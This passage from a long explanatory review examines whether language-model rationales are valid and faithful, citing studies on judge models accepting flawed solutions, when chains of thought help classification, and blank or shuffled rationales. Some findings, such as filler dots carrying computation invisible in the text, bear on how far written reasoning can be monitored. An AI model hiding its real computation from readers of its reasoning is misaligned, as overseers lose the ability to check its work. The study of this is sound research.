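The scores also don't measure whether a rationale influenced the model's answer, because the evaluators are separate models that only read the finished text. In one comparison on ECQA, Chen and colleagues had a model write some rationales before its answers and others after them. The ones written afterwards scored slightly higher, 0.58 against 0.56, though they can't have influenced answers the model had already given.

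### Checking the steps

The strictest validity checkers are programs that apply the rules of logic or arithmetic. In one example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model concluded that something was "controlled" because it was operational and had dispensers. The puzzle included a rule that justified this inference, but the model hadn't cited it. A formal verifier rejected the step, while language models acting as judges accepted it, apparently by supplying the missing rule themselves. People routinely leave out such premises, so a formal verifier would probably reject most rationales in ordinary prose, including good ones.

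Arithmetic is easier to check. In *EngTrace* (2025), which covers engineering problems, an expert read 189 steps that an arithmetic checker had flagged and confirmed errors in 171. A language model judge did worse on solutions with correct final answers, where only 7 of its 15 flags were real errors. Together, the two checks found 36% of the flawed steps in those solutions.

Models can often give correct answers with flawed solutions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual study of 455 olympiad problems, in which only 12.5% of the correct final answers from OpenAI's o1 and none of those from DeepSeek R1 came with fully correct reasoning. These are early reasoning models, and the 2026 paper's own tests suggest that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning is smaller in the best models.

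Judges can easily miss such flaws because they tend to go by the final answer. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct maths solutions and left the final answer alone. Their three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. The two larger judges' acceptance rates fell sharply only when the final answer was wrong, and fell less if the chain had been edited to match it.

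A judge might take a single wrong digit for a typing error when the later steps continue from the right value. But Taşaltı and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Sun and colleagues in which frontier judges rated as flawless up to half of the solutions with invalid reasoning and valid answers.

Other results are more encouraging. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers when they came with their natural chains. It accepted 39.2% when false statements were added at the end of the chain and 18.4% when they were added at the start, so it reacted to the content, mostly at the beginning. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models judge the correctness of proofs well, although the cheaper models it tried were too inaccurate or favoured certain models' work. In *Solver to System* (2026), a human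 expert audited 20 explanations of why a piece of simulation code was faulty and largely agreed with the judge. Each program had a definite defect to identify, which probably made judging easier.

*C2-Faith* (2026) examined how OpenAI's o4-mini judged altered reasoning steps. The model tended to catch alterations in steps containing fractions, roots or sums, and to miss them in steps with procedural words such as "let" and "substitute". A rationale for a topic label, such as "business" for a news item, has no mathematical symbols to check, so I expect judges to do worse on it.

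A judge may also trust the question too much. One problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university mathematics, asked for a proof of a false statement. Human graders gave zero to solutions that claimed to prove it, but nearly every frontier judge gave them 0.9 out of 1.

### Asking a model to find its own planted fault

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models write correct answers with deliberately wrong explanations, presented as if they were sound. In the prompt's example, 2 + 2 is 4 "because adding two and two gives five". Each model then had to say, yes or no, whether its own text combined a correct answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning.

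The models answered yes 79% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o answered yes every time, and GPT-5 only 47% of the time. The average fell to 46% when the models had to write and then recognise an incomplete explanation.

These figures measure agreement between a model's two roles, and a low or high score can have several causes. GPT-5 may have missed its own faults, or it may have written explanations that weren't really wrong. GPT-4o's perfect score doesn't prove skill, because the expected reply was always "yes" and a model that agreed with everything would also score 100%. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate this tendency to agree from consistency.

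The result for incomplete explanations is even harder to interpret. In the prompt's example, the question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the supposedly incomplete explanation is that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. That rules out the other three options, which is enough to answer the question, so a model could reasonably judge the explanation complete.

### What "helpful" left unmeasured

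In the quality check, GPT-4o approved 359 of 360 training rationales, although training on such rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of 18 datasets. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct answer and asked whether the steps were "helpful for getting the correct answer", but not whether each step followed or whether the rationale added anything. A judge that relies on the final answer would approve nearly all of these rationales, because the training set contained only those that had reached the correct answer.

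The check also had no control. Mixing in some rationales with known faults, as Taşaltı and colleagues did with maths solutions, would have shown whether GPT-4o approved those less often. Without that comparison, the 359 approvals could mean that the rationales were good or that GPT-4o approved too readily. The samples were also small. Even with a perfect judge, finding no bad rationales among 20 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with up to about 14% of the rationales in that dataset being bad.

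More importantly, GPT-4o judged the rationales used for training, but the mistakes came with rationales that the smaller model wrote after training. A rationale can help a reader who already has the answer and still be a poor example for a system that has to write its own. Training on rationales still lowered accuracy on some tasks even when Zhu and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 as the writer with GPT-4o-mini or the much larger LLaMA-3.1-70B.

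## Which tasks call for written reasoning, and why classification often does not

Training on rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets but raised it a great deal in arithmetic. Much of this difference comes from the tasks. Written steps help when a model has to work out intermediate steps before it can answer, and labeling a film review or a news item often doesn't require any.

### One cue or several steps

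Suppose a café sells 14 coffees at £3 each and 9 teas at £2 each, then refunds £5. To work out how much the café keeps, a person might write down 42, 18, 60 and finally 55. The first three numbers appear in neither the question nor the answer, and the later steps use them.

Suppose a model has to label the sentiment of the review "The plot was dull and I left halfway through." The word "dull" is enough to decide the label. There is no intermediate result to write down, so a model that has to give reasons can do little more than quote the review or restate the label. Zhu and colleagues explain trivial rationales in much the same way, writing that in simple tasks such as sentiment and topic classification, "conclusions can be jumped to without much reasoning content".

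Some classification does involve steps. For the question about Willie Davis, a model could first infer that the answer is a fielding position and then choose the TREC class that covers positions. Neither the question nor the label states that first result, so a rationale that included it would have been better than the trivial one.

Whether a step needs writing down also depends on the model. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models simple reasoning problems. Long chains of thought helped mainly models with fewer than about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models could usually solve the problems without them.

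### Gains in arithmetic, losses elsewhere

Fine-tuning with rationales beat fine-tuning on labels alone by more than 40 points on all four arithmetic datasets that Zhu and colleagues used, including by 50.9 points on GSM8K. It also raised accuracy on two sets of school science questions, with a larger gain on the harder set.

The 11 losses varied in size. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, accuracy fell by 9.2 points, and it still fell by 4.7 after a search for better training settings. On CR, a sentiment task that labels customer reviews as positive or negative, it fell by only 0.2 points. Rationales may often neither help nor hurt accuracy on such tasks.

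Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. They measured confidence by how many of the model's ten answers to a question agreed. If nine answers are "negative" and one is "positive", the model answers "negative" with 90% confidence, and a well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time at that level.

To get one number for a dataset, they grouped the answers by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

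ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy of the group − average confidence of the group|

Suppose a model labels 100 reviews, answering ten times for each. On 60 reviews, all ten answers agree but only 51 labels are right, so accuracy is 85% and the gap between agreement and accuracy is 15 points. On the other 40, seven of the ten answers agree and 26 labels are right, so accuracy is 65% and the gap is 5 points. The calibration error, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

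Models trained with rationales were better calibrated than label-only models on 12 of the 18 datasets. Accuracy fell on 11, so on at least five datasets the rationales made the model less accurate but its confidence more trustworthy. Calibration improved most on the four arithmetic sets and the harder science set, where the average calibration error was 0.506 after label-only fine-tuning and 0.059 after training with rationales.

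Zhu and colleagues suggest that label-only training keeps raising the model's confidence in its labels even after it gets them right, and that having to learn a whole rationale interferes with this. Part of the improvement in calibration probably comes from higher accuracy alone. If a model's ten answers always agree, its confidence is always 100% and its calibration error equals its error rate, so any gain in accuracy also improves calibration. The changes in accuracy and calibration were in fact closely correlated (0.97). Better calibration is therefore not evidence that the rationales were sound.

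### Predicting the gain from length

Zhu and colleagues expected harder tasks to gain more from rationales, and used length as a rough measure of difficulty. They had LLaMA-2, before any of this training, write rationales for each dataset, and fitted a line to the results:

ΔAcc = 0.0029 × length − 0.5567

Here ΔAcc is the change in accuracy from training with rationales instead of bare labels, and length is the average length of LLaMA-2's rationales. The line crosses zero at a length of about 192 (0.5567 / 0.0029). It predicts a loss of 12 points at a length of 150 and a gain of 46 points at 350.

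The paper doesn't give the unit for length, but it is probably characters. It lists the average length for Winogrande as 233.3 in one place and 32 tokens in another, although these may be different sets of rationales. If the unit is characters, the break-even point is only about two short sentences.

This is a loose rule, since length accounts for about half of the variation in gain between datasets (a correlation of 0.71). With the length of GPT-3.5's rationales instead, the correlation was 0.001, so the figure of 192 shouldn't be applied to text from other models.

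A second line predicts the gain from label-only accuracy. The paper gives it as ΔAcc = 0.8031 × accuracy + 0.6730, which can't be right, because it predicts a gain of at least 67 points on every dataset. The paper's plot slopes downward, so the formula is probably missing a minus sign. With that correction, which still needs confirming, rationales would stop helping once label-only accuracy reached about 84%. Some of this decline would be unavoidable, since a model that already gets 95% right can gain at most 5 points.

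### The same divide with prompting

Training on another model's rationales may be the problem, and a capable model might do better with its own. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected the evidence on prompting from just before reasoning models became common. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, for a total of 1,218 comparisons.

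Chains of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking a coin through a series of flips, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues don't count this small difference as a success, because the chain uses more computation. A fair comparison would give the direct method as much computation, for example by combining its answers to several prompts.

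They call a problem symbolic if it fits a natural and widely agreed formal system. For example, "12 × 4" is symbolic, but a question about where on a river you could hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day is not. By this definition, most sentiment labelling isn't symbolic either, because no agreed rules exist for turning a review into an expression that a program could solve.

"To CoT or not to CoT?" tested 14 models. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, up to 95% of the total gain from chains of thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. An equals sign is a crude marker, but it usually means that there was something to calculate. The paper also separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying out the plan. Chains of thought helped mostly with carrying out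 the plan, which produces the intermediate results, but ordinary solver programs did this better.

Written steps also improved results on a few datasets outside mathematics and logic, including one on what a sentence implies, so the type of task gives only a first guess at whether they will help.

### Reasoning models on classification tasks

Reasoning models are trained to write long chains of thought, so they might benefit more from them. Many recent models are hybrids with a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. This allows a cleaner comparison, because the answers with and without thinking come from the same model.

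On arithmetic, the gain from thinking grows with the amount of work a problem requires. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, thinking raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B, a large model that can run with thinking on or off, from 97% to 100% on the easiest school problems and from 75% to 92% on GSM8K. Even with thinking off, the model wrote an average of 118 words per GSM8K problem, so the test compared short written working with long. On tasks that mostly required recalling or finding a fact, thinking made almost no difference.

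In Zhang and colleagues' date arithmetic results, thinking helped most on the hardest problems, though the model still failed most of them. Thinking added 4 points at the easiest of five levels and 37 at the hardest, where accuracy rose from 9% to 45%. These results don't fit very well with their conclusion that thinking helps only in a narrow middle range of difficulty.

Results for classification are more mixed. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared direct answers with six ways of prompting for reasoning, on datasets that included AG News, TREC, film reviews and sarcasm. A plain chain of thought typically improved the larger models' scores by 1% to 3%. More elaborate methods, such as searching a tree of possible arguments, often did no better than direct answers and sometimes made small models worse. Many of the methods used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as direct answers.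 So written reasons can help a little with topic and sentiment labels, at least when a large model writes its own.

In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) tested seven hybrid models on datasets with 2, 5 and 27 possible labels. They used F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed and wrongly applied labels. The table gives the average change in F1 from switching thinking on, with no examples in the prompt. The last column also includes a second comparison for each model, between its best score with thinking on and its best with thinking off, across prompts with different numbers of examples.

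| Dataset | Labels | Average change in F1 | Comparisons where thinking helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | +0.5 | 9 of 14 |
| Product reviews | 5 | +0.5 | 6 of 14 |
| Emotions in social media posts | 27 | +4.3 | 12 of 14 |

The small average for product reviews conceals large changes in both directions, from a loss of 10.2 points to a gain of 12.2.

In their summary, Huang and Wang make a stronger case against reasoning, reporting a loss of up to 19.9 points on two-label sentiment. That figure compares DeepSeek-R1 with its base model, DeepSeek-V3. The two models also differ in their training, so reasoning may not have caused the loss. When the prompt included examples, both models scored 99.3.

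Huang and Wang read some of the outputs and suggest why thinking sometimes made results worse. Given a clearly positive film review, a thinking model often looks for a counterpoint, such as a weak subplot, and this occasionally leads it to the wrong label. The same habit helps it tell disappointment from sadness, where the cues are subtle. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the three datasets differ in more than the number of labels.

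### When the label records a first impression

Financial news is a clearer case of reasoning doing harm. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (Vamvourellis and Mehta, 2025) tested several prompts on 4,845 sentences that people with financial knowledge had labelled positive, neutral or negative. One of the prompts asked for the label first and an explanation afterwards. The scores below are F1, from 0 to 1, averaged over the three labels. All the annotators agreed on the "clear" sentences, and only 50–65% agreed on the "disputed" ones.

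| Prompt | GPT-4o, clear | GPT-4o, disputed | GPT-4.1, clear | GPT-4.1, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.895 | 0.561 | 0.890 | 0.552 |
| Label, then explanation | 0.865 | 0.560 | 0.830 | 0.537 |
| Short reasoning, then label | 0.841 | 0.548 | 0.776 | 0.504 |
| Long reasoning, then label | 0.866 | 0.505 | 0.799 | 0.534 |

The label alone did best in every column. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model that reasons internally regardless of the prompt, had the lowest scores overall.

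Vamvourellis and Mehta blame overthinking, but the second row suggests that this is only part of the cause. On the clear sentences, both models scored lower when they gave a label and then an explanation than when they gave only a label, even though an explanation that comes after the label can't have changed it. This drop is about half as large as the one for short reasoning. Something else in the prompt, perhaps the request for an explanation, must have affected the labels before the models wrote any reasons.

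The models' reasoning was sometimes reasonable even when their answers differed from the labels. Annotators generally labelled even a 1% rise in sales as positive. Models that wrote longer chains sometimes called such a rise neutral or negative because it was too small to matter, which Vamvourellis and Mehta consider economically sound. The labels record how the sentences struck the annotators, and careful reasoning can lead to a different answer, as it can for the Sun Microsystems item in AG News. In other cases, the models read too much into a sentence. When a neutral sentence mentioned that a company was present in a few American towns, o3-mini took this as a sign of growth and answered "positive".

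Some of the sentences also needed a small inference. For example, a "smaller loss" is good news, although both words sound bad. FinBERT, an older type of model trained specifically for financial sentiment, consistently got these sentences wrong, while the three OpenAI models got them right. Combining the two words is a kind of reasoning step, but a large model can apparently do it without writing it down.

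Thinking may help more with difficult labels than the sentiment results suggest. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test in which models sort astronomical observations into five classes, compared thinking with direct answers in five model families. It reports that, among the models that could use thinking at all, the stronger ones gained more. Models have improved a good deal since most of the earlier studies, so thinking may help more now than it did then.

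### Thinking past the right answer

A long chain of thought can also lead a model away from a correct answer it had already reached. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) looked for this by cutting each chain off after every step and forcing the model to answer. The paper uses "harmful overthinking" for cases where the model was right at some point but wrong at the end, and "verbose overthinking" for cases where it stayed right but kept writing, which only wastes time.

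Qwen3 showed harmful overthinking on 22% of the questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and on 33% of those in the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. But using its usual chain of thought instead of none still raised its accuracy from 37% to 56% on GPQA and from 25% to 58% on AIME.

If the model had always stopped at its first right answer, it would have scored 78% and 92%. Nobody can use this method in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer in advance. Some of the gain is also luck. Qwen3's chains on GPQA averaged more than 100 steps, and a model that is guessing on a multiple-choice question will probably hit the right option at one of them. Caldarella and colleagues reply that, in their tests with images, harmful overthinking was more common on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, where lucky hits are easier. That is a fair point for hard problems,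 but the measure would mean very little for sentiment classification with only two labels, because a model that changed its answer even once would count as having been right at some stage.

Ending each chain as soon as the answer had stayed the same for two steps in a row cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but it also lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 63.2%.

Written reasoning can lower accuracy even on a task with obvious steps, such as checking whether a string of letters is a palindrome by comparing the first letter with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B on this task. When the prompt contained no examples, thinking raised the model's accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. With four examples, thinking lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6%, mostly because the model failed to recognise real palindromes. Another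 model, Gemma4-31B, did about equally well with and without thinking on this task and three other easy ones. A small change in the prompt can evidently determine whether thinking helps or hurts, so one comparison with one prompt isn't enough to decide whether a task calls for written reasoning.

There is also good evidence that thinking usually does little harm on easy questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes simple questions from 72 fields, such as how many centimetres there are in a metre-long rod. Thinking raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 95.9% to 98.1% and that of Anthropic's Sonnet 4 from 97.4% to 99.3%. The results for Qwen3 models, broken down by type of answer, showed little sign of significant harm. The main drawback was length, since Qwen3-8B wrote nearly 1,600 tokens of thinking per question. These questions have definite answers, so a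 model that thinks for too long has less opportunity to reason its way from a right answer to a wrong one than it does with a financial headline.

### Compare before reading

These results suggest comparing a model's accuracy on a task with and without rationales before drawing conclusions from the rationales. The comparison should use the same model, the same questions and prompts that are as similar as possible. The financial results are a reason to add a third prompt, which asks for the label first and the explanation afterwards. If accuracy with that prompt is also lower than with the label alone, the written reasons can't be the whole cause of the drop. Because of the palindrome results, it is also worth running the comparison both with and without examples in the prompt.

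A small difference in accuracy can be due to chance. Suppose a shop tests its message sorter on 200 messages, and the version that reasons first gets 3 percentage points more right. There might be 18 messages that only the reasoning version got right and 12 that only the direct version did. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36% of the time. Larni and colleagues make this kind of comparison with McNemar's test, which ignores the questions that both versions got right or both got wrong.

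If reasoning clearly improves accuracy, the extra text is helping the model, although the benefit could come from the extra computation and not the content. If accuracy clearly falls, but not in the label-first version, the text is probably affecting the answers, and faulty steps may be causing errors. If there is no difference, the task doesn't need written reasons, at least for that model, and trivial ones are unsurprising. But equal accuracy doesn't show that the text had no effect on the labels. In the shop's test, the two versions had nearly equal accuracy, yet they gave different labels to at least 30 of the 200 messages.

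## Testing whether the meaning of the steps matters

A rationale can change a model's accuracy through its meaning, or simply by adding text between the question and the answer. Researchers separate the two with a substitution test. They replace the rationales with text of similar length or form that is blank, wrong or about something else, and then compare accuracy. If R is the accuracy with real rationales, S with substitutes and N with none, the total effect splits into two parts:

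R − N = (R − S) + (S − N)

The first bracket measures what the meaning of the steps contributes, and the second covers everything else, such as the format and the extra computation. Blank substitutes separate these effects most clearly, because a misleading substitute can itself lower S and make the original meaning look more useful than it was.

The substitute rationales can go into the training data or the worked examples of a prompt. Editing the chain of thought a model has just written is a different test.

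### Blank rationales

Zhu and colleagues tested why rationales had lowered accuracy by replacing every training rationale with numbered placeholder tokens. The number of tokens matched the average rationale length in each dataset, which was 38 for QQP, 32 for Winogrande and 55 for WiC, a task of deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy returned to about the level of label-only fine-tuning. They concluded that the meaning of the rationales must have lowered accuracy, rather than the format or the extra computation.

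The first half of that conclusion is well supported for these three datasets, but the second is less certain because a blank run not only lacks meaning but is also the same for every question. The model learns it almost at once, while varied rationales take up much of the training. Some of the loss could come from this difference, whatever the rationales mean. Rationales taken from other questions would have been a useful second control, since they are just as varied but have no bearing on the answer.

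None of the three datasets involves arithmetic, sentiment or topics. Testing blank rationales on GSM8K, where real rationales had helped a great deal, would have shown how much of the gain came from the written steps.

### When blank text helps

Blank text only reversed a loss of accuracy for LLaMA-2-7B, but it has made other models more accurate. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* describes a small transformer, with 34 million parameters, that learned to decide whether a list of number pairs contains three pairs whose first numbers and second numbers each add up to a multiple of 10. For example, (1, 0), (7, 3) and (2, 7) qualify because both sums are 10. With a row of dots before the answer, the model reached 100% accuracy on lists where it did poorly without the dots.

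Dots help here because the puzzle splits into independent parts. At each dot, the model can add two of the pairs, and a later layer can check whether a third pair completes the sum. Dots can't replace steps that each need the written result of the one before. The model also needed special training, in which some examples had the intermediate sums written out where the others had dots. When the written steps in these examples depended on each other, as they usually do in human reasoning, the model didn't learn to use the dots. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, did no better with dots on common tests.

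Filler does improve some newer models' accuracy, even without training on it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 with dots, counting or the alphabet between the question and the answer. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on adding a number to a numerical fact, such as Mozart's age at death, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. It gained only 3 points when adding two such facts, and Qwen 3 480B gained nothing on addition. Scrambled counting helped less than counting in order, so the benefit depends partly on which filler is used.

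Brauer and colleagues also recovered 82–94% of intermediate results, such as Mozart's age, from the models' internal activity at the filler tokens. When they copied the activity at 100 dots from one question into another, the model gave the answer that fitted the first question 13% of the time. The dots evidently carried part of the calculation, though a reader could not have seen it in the text.

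### Flawed examples in a prompt

Earlier experiments changed the worked examples in a prompt. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) used a problem in which Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid rationale adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one subtracts 32 from 42, adds 35, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. An irrelevant rationale is about a woman growing her hair, with different numbers and a different answer. The table gives the accuracy of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, on new questions from GSM8K.

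| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% |
| Valid steps | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps about the right question | 39.5% |
| Steps about something else | 11.0% |

The paper reports that invalid examples keep more than 80% of the performance, which is true of raw accuracy. They kept 73% of the gain over answers alone, or 24.1 of 33.1 points. The 9-point difference is too large to attribute to chance. Of the 196 questions that were answered correctly with only one of the two prompts, 134 were answered correctly with the valid one.

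When Wang and colleagues read the model's rationales for the new questions, they found sound steps in almost all of those with right answers, despite the nonsense in the examples. The right answers therefore don't show that the model could do without valid steps. It probably knew how to do this kind of arithmetic already, and the examples only prompted it to write out steps about the question at hand. By contrast, 15 of 20 rationales that the model wrote after reading the irrelevant examples were about something else, and cats and dogs were a recurring topic.

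Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the test on 23 harder tasks with another OpenAI model, Codex. One of their invalid examples simplified a logical expression on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives. On average, invalid examples did nearly as well as valid ones and better than examples that gave only answers. At least three of the standard prompts for these tasks already contained mistakes. One gave −61 × −3 as 123 instead of 183.

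Bad content did much more harm in Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*. They kept the correct steps and answers but inserted extra lines between the steps. One task was addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. An irrelevant line might list the Earth's five oceans, while a misleading one might give a sum worked in ordinary base 10. GPT-3.5 scored 46.4% with clean examples. Irrelevant lines lowered this to between 39.3% and 26.6%, and misleading lines to between 23.2% and 6.0%, depending on how many were inserted. The model scored 7.2% with no examples at all, slightly higher than with the most misleading ones.

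The same paper also moved whole rationales from one example to another, and accuracy fell only to 34.5%. A moved rationale doesn't fit its question, but it is still correct base-9 addition and can show the model the method.

Prior knowledge probably explains part of the difference from the earlier results. GPT-3.5 had to learn base-9 addition from the prompt, while InstructGPT could use what it already knew about word problems. On questions about family relations, where GPT-3.5 scored 40% without examples, misleading lines lowered its score by at most 17.4 points, compared with 40.4 in base 9. But prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 was also weak without examples at turning commands into action codes, yet misleading lines lowered its score there by only 10 points. The form of the errors may matter too. A base-10 sum in the middle of a base-9 calculation looks like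 part of the method, so a model could easily copy it.

### Search records from the wrong maze

Even when the examples in a prompt have bad steps, the model may write much better ones for a new question. Training on bad steps is a harder test, because the model learns to write bad steps itself. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025; final journal version 2026) did this with steps that a program could check.

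The task is to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. A standard algorithm called A* solves it by giving each cell n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of moves from the start to the cell, and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance from the cell to the goal, ignoring walls. The algorithm repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score, closes it, and adds its open neighbours to a list, until it reaches the goal. A trace records each of these operations with the cell's coordinates and its values of g(n) and h(n).

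Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned to write only the final path. Others learned to write the correct A* trace, a record of the search through the maze, before the path. For the rest, the researchers shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with its own correct path but a trace from a different maze. The table shows how often models trained on one type of maze found a valid path.

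| Test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Traces from other mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Similar, also without loops | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

For the first row, the formula gives 69.9 = −3.4 + 73.3. Writing a trace greatly improved performance, but the trace's meaning contributed nothing. The shuffled-trace models wrote no valid traces. Shuffled traces had an even larger advantage when the training mazes had randomly placed walls, scoring 89.1% on new mazes of that type, compared with 56.2% for unshuffled traces.

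Because all the shuffled traces were useless, a model can learn to ignore their content and find the path from the maze itself. The traces may then serve as filler that gives the model room to compute, though confirming this would require a test with blank traces of the same length. The results for partly shuffled data fit this explanation. With a mixture, the model has no way to distinguish useful traces from useless ones. Accuracy dropped when only some of the traces came from other mazes, and recovered as their share approached 100%.

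Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then gave the right path. Invalid traces preceded 2.3% of right answers in the first row of the table, 18.9% with the randomly placed walls, and 48% in a separate experiment on mazes that needed much longer searches than any in training. But the checker rejected a whole trace for one wrong operation. A trace of 4,000 tokens contains about 800 operations, so a model that got each one right 99.9% of the time would write a perfect trace only 45% of the time. Many of the invalid traces could therefore have been nearly correct and still have guided the answer.

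Further training with reinforcement learning raised the random-walls model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This result is harder to explain away, because the traces should also have improved if the model had got better at finding paths by learning to run A* better.

### Wrong steps in the right procedure

A rationale can also have wrong details but follow a sensible procedure. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) studied a task where the model decides whether two numbers in a company's documents refer to the same fact. The procedure is always the same: find both numbers, work out what each one measures, match the names and dates, and compare.

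Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 rationales written by people, then trained it with reinforcement learning on a much larger set of questions and answers. In one version, they first used GPT-4.1 to make a quarter of the rationales wrong while keeping the procedure those rationales followed. The errors lowered F1 by about 2 points after fine-tuning, but the gap disappeared after reinforcement learning, when the scores were 77.7 with the errors and 77.2 without them.

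Pang and colleagues conclude that the procedure matters more than the correctness of individual rationales. That may be right, but this test could hardly have shown a large loss. Three quarters of the rationales were still correct, and correct rationales had added only about 3 points to the 74.3 that reinforcement learning reached without any.

They then replaced the human rationales with 1,000 written by a larger Qwen model, which worked from a description of the procedure and two examples, without seeing the answers. On annual reports, these led to an F1 of 83.6, compared with 83.2 for 10,000 human rationales. On a second task, sorting bank transactions into 62 purposes, the scores were 87.9 with the model's rationales and 87.2 with the same number of human ones. The paper counts sentiment and topic labelling among the tasks with a fixed procedure, although it tests neither. The AG News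 labels lack the clear criteria that a fixed procedure needs.

### Why the results differ, and how far they carry over

These experiments conflict less than they seem to. The invalid examples of 2022 and 2023 changed the prompt, so the model could still rely heavily on its own steps even though the examples had little effect. The shuffled traces changed what the model learned to write. It could learn to disregard them because they were never useful, but base-10 sums mixed in with correct base-9 steps are much harder to disregard.

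This may also explain why rationales did harm in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Every rationale in their training data led to the right answer, so the model could learn to rely on whatever rationale it wrote. Its own rationales for new questions were less dependable, and it may have followed them to wrong answers, a risk that blank rationales don't pose.

The maze results only partly hold for models that already know a language. A model trained from scratch on mazes has a vocabulary of 944 tokens and has never seen them used for anything else. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general model, on 50,000 mazes with the traces written out in English. They describe the results as largely consistent with those of the small models, because even shuffled traces raised accuracy far above that of the untrained model, but so did training on paths alone. In the long corridors,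 Qwen3-8B scored 78.2% after training on paths alone, 99.3% with correct traces and 76.6% with shuffled ones. Correct traces therefore raised accuracy by 21.1 points over paths alone and by 22.7 points over shuffled traces, so here the whole gain came from the meaning. In the caves, both kinds of trace lowered accuracy compared with paths alone, shuffled ones by 23.4 points.

Correct traces don't guarantee good answers in general models, however. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports on small general models trained to answer questions using different kinds of trace. Traces that a program generated and could verify led to the lowest accuracy, and long, unverified ones from DeepSeek's R1 usually led to the highest. These traces differ in length and style as well as correctness, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of meaning. With Llama-3.2-1B, correct traces came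 before wrong answers in up to 95% of cases on one dataset, but no more than 5.5% on another.

The filler experiments are the most direct evidence that meaningless text can help the largest models, but they involved only short calculations. The maze experiments prove that a network can benefit from writing steps without using their meaning. This doesn't establish that commercial reasoning models work the same way, though *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) takes a similarly sceptical view of them.

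Sentiment and topic labelling still lack this kind of test, which would be easy to run. A team could fine-tune one copy of a model on film reviews paired with their own rationales, and a second on the same reviews paired with rationales from other reviews with the same label. If both copies were equally accurate, the rationales' details about each film would have contributed nothing to accuracy. A third copy, trained with blank rationales, would show whether the written rationales improved accuracy more than filler did.

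## Testing whether the answer depends on the written steps

A substitution test compares accuracy across a whole dataset, so it can't show whether a particular answer depended on the rationale before it. To find out, a tester can edit the model's own chain of thought and have the model answer again. In the earlier notation, the tester changes the rationale z to z′, leaves the question x alone, and compares P(y | x, z) with P(y | x, z′), where y is the original answer. A changed answer suggests that the model was using the edited part. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, partly because the model can still read the question.

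### Four ways to edit a chain

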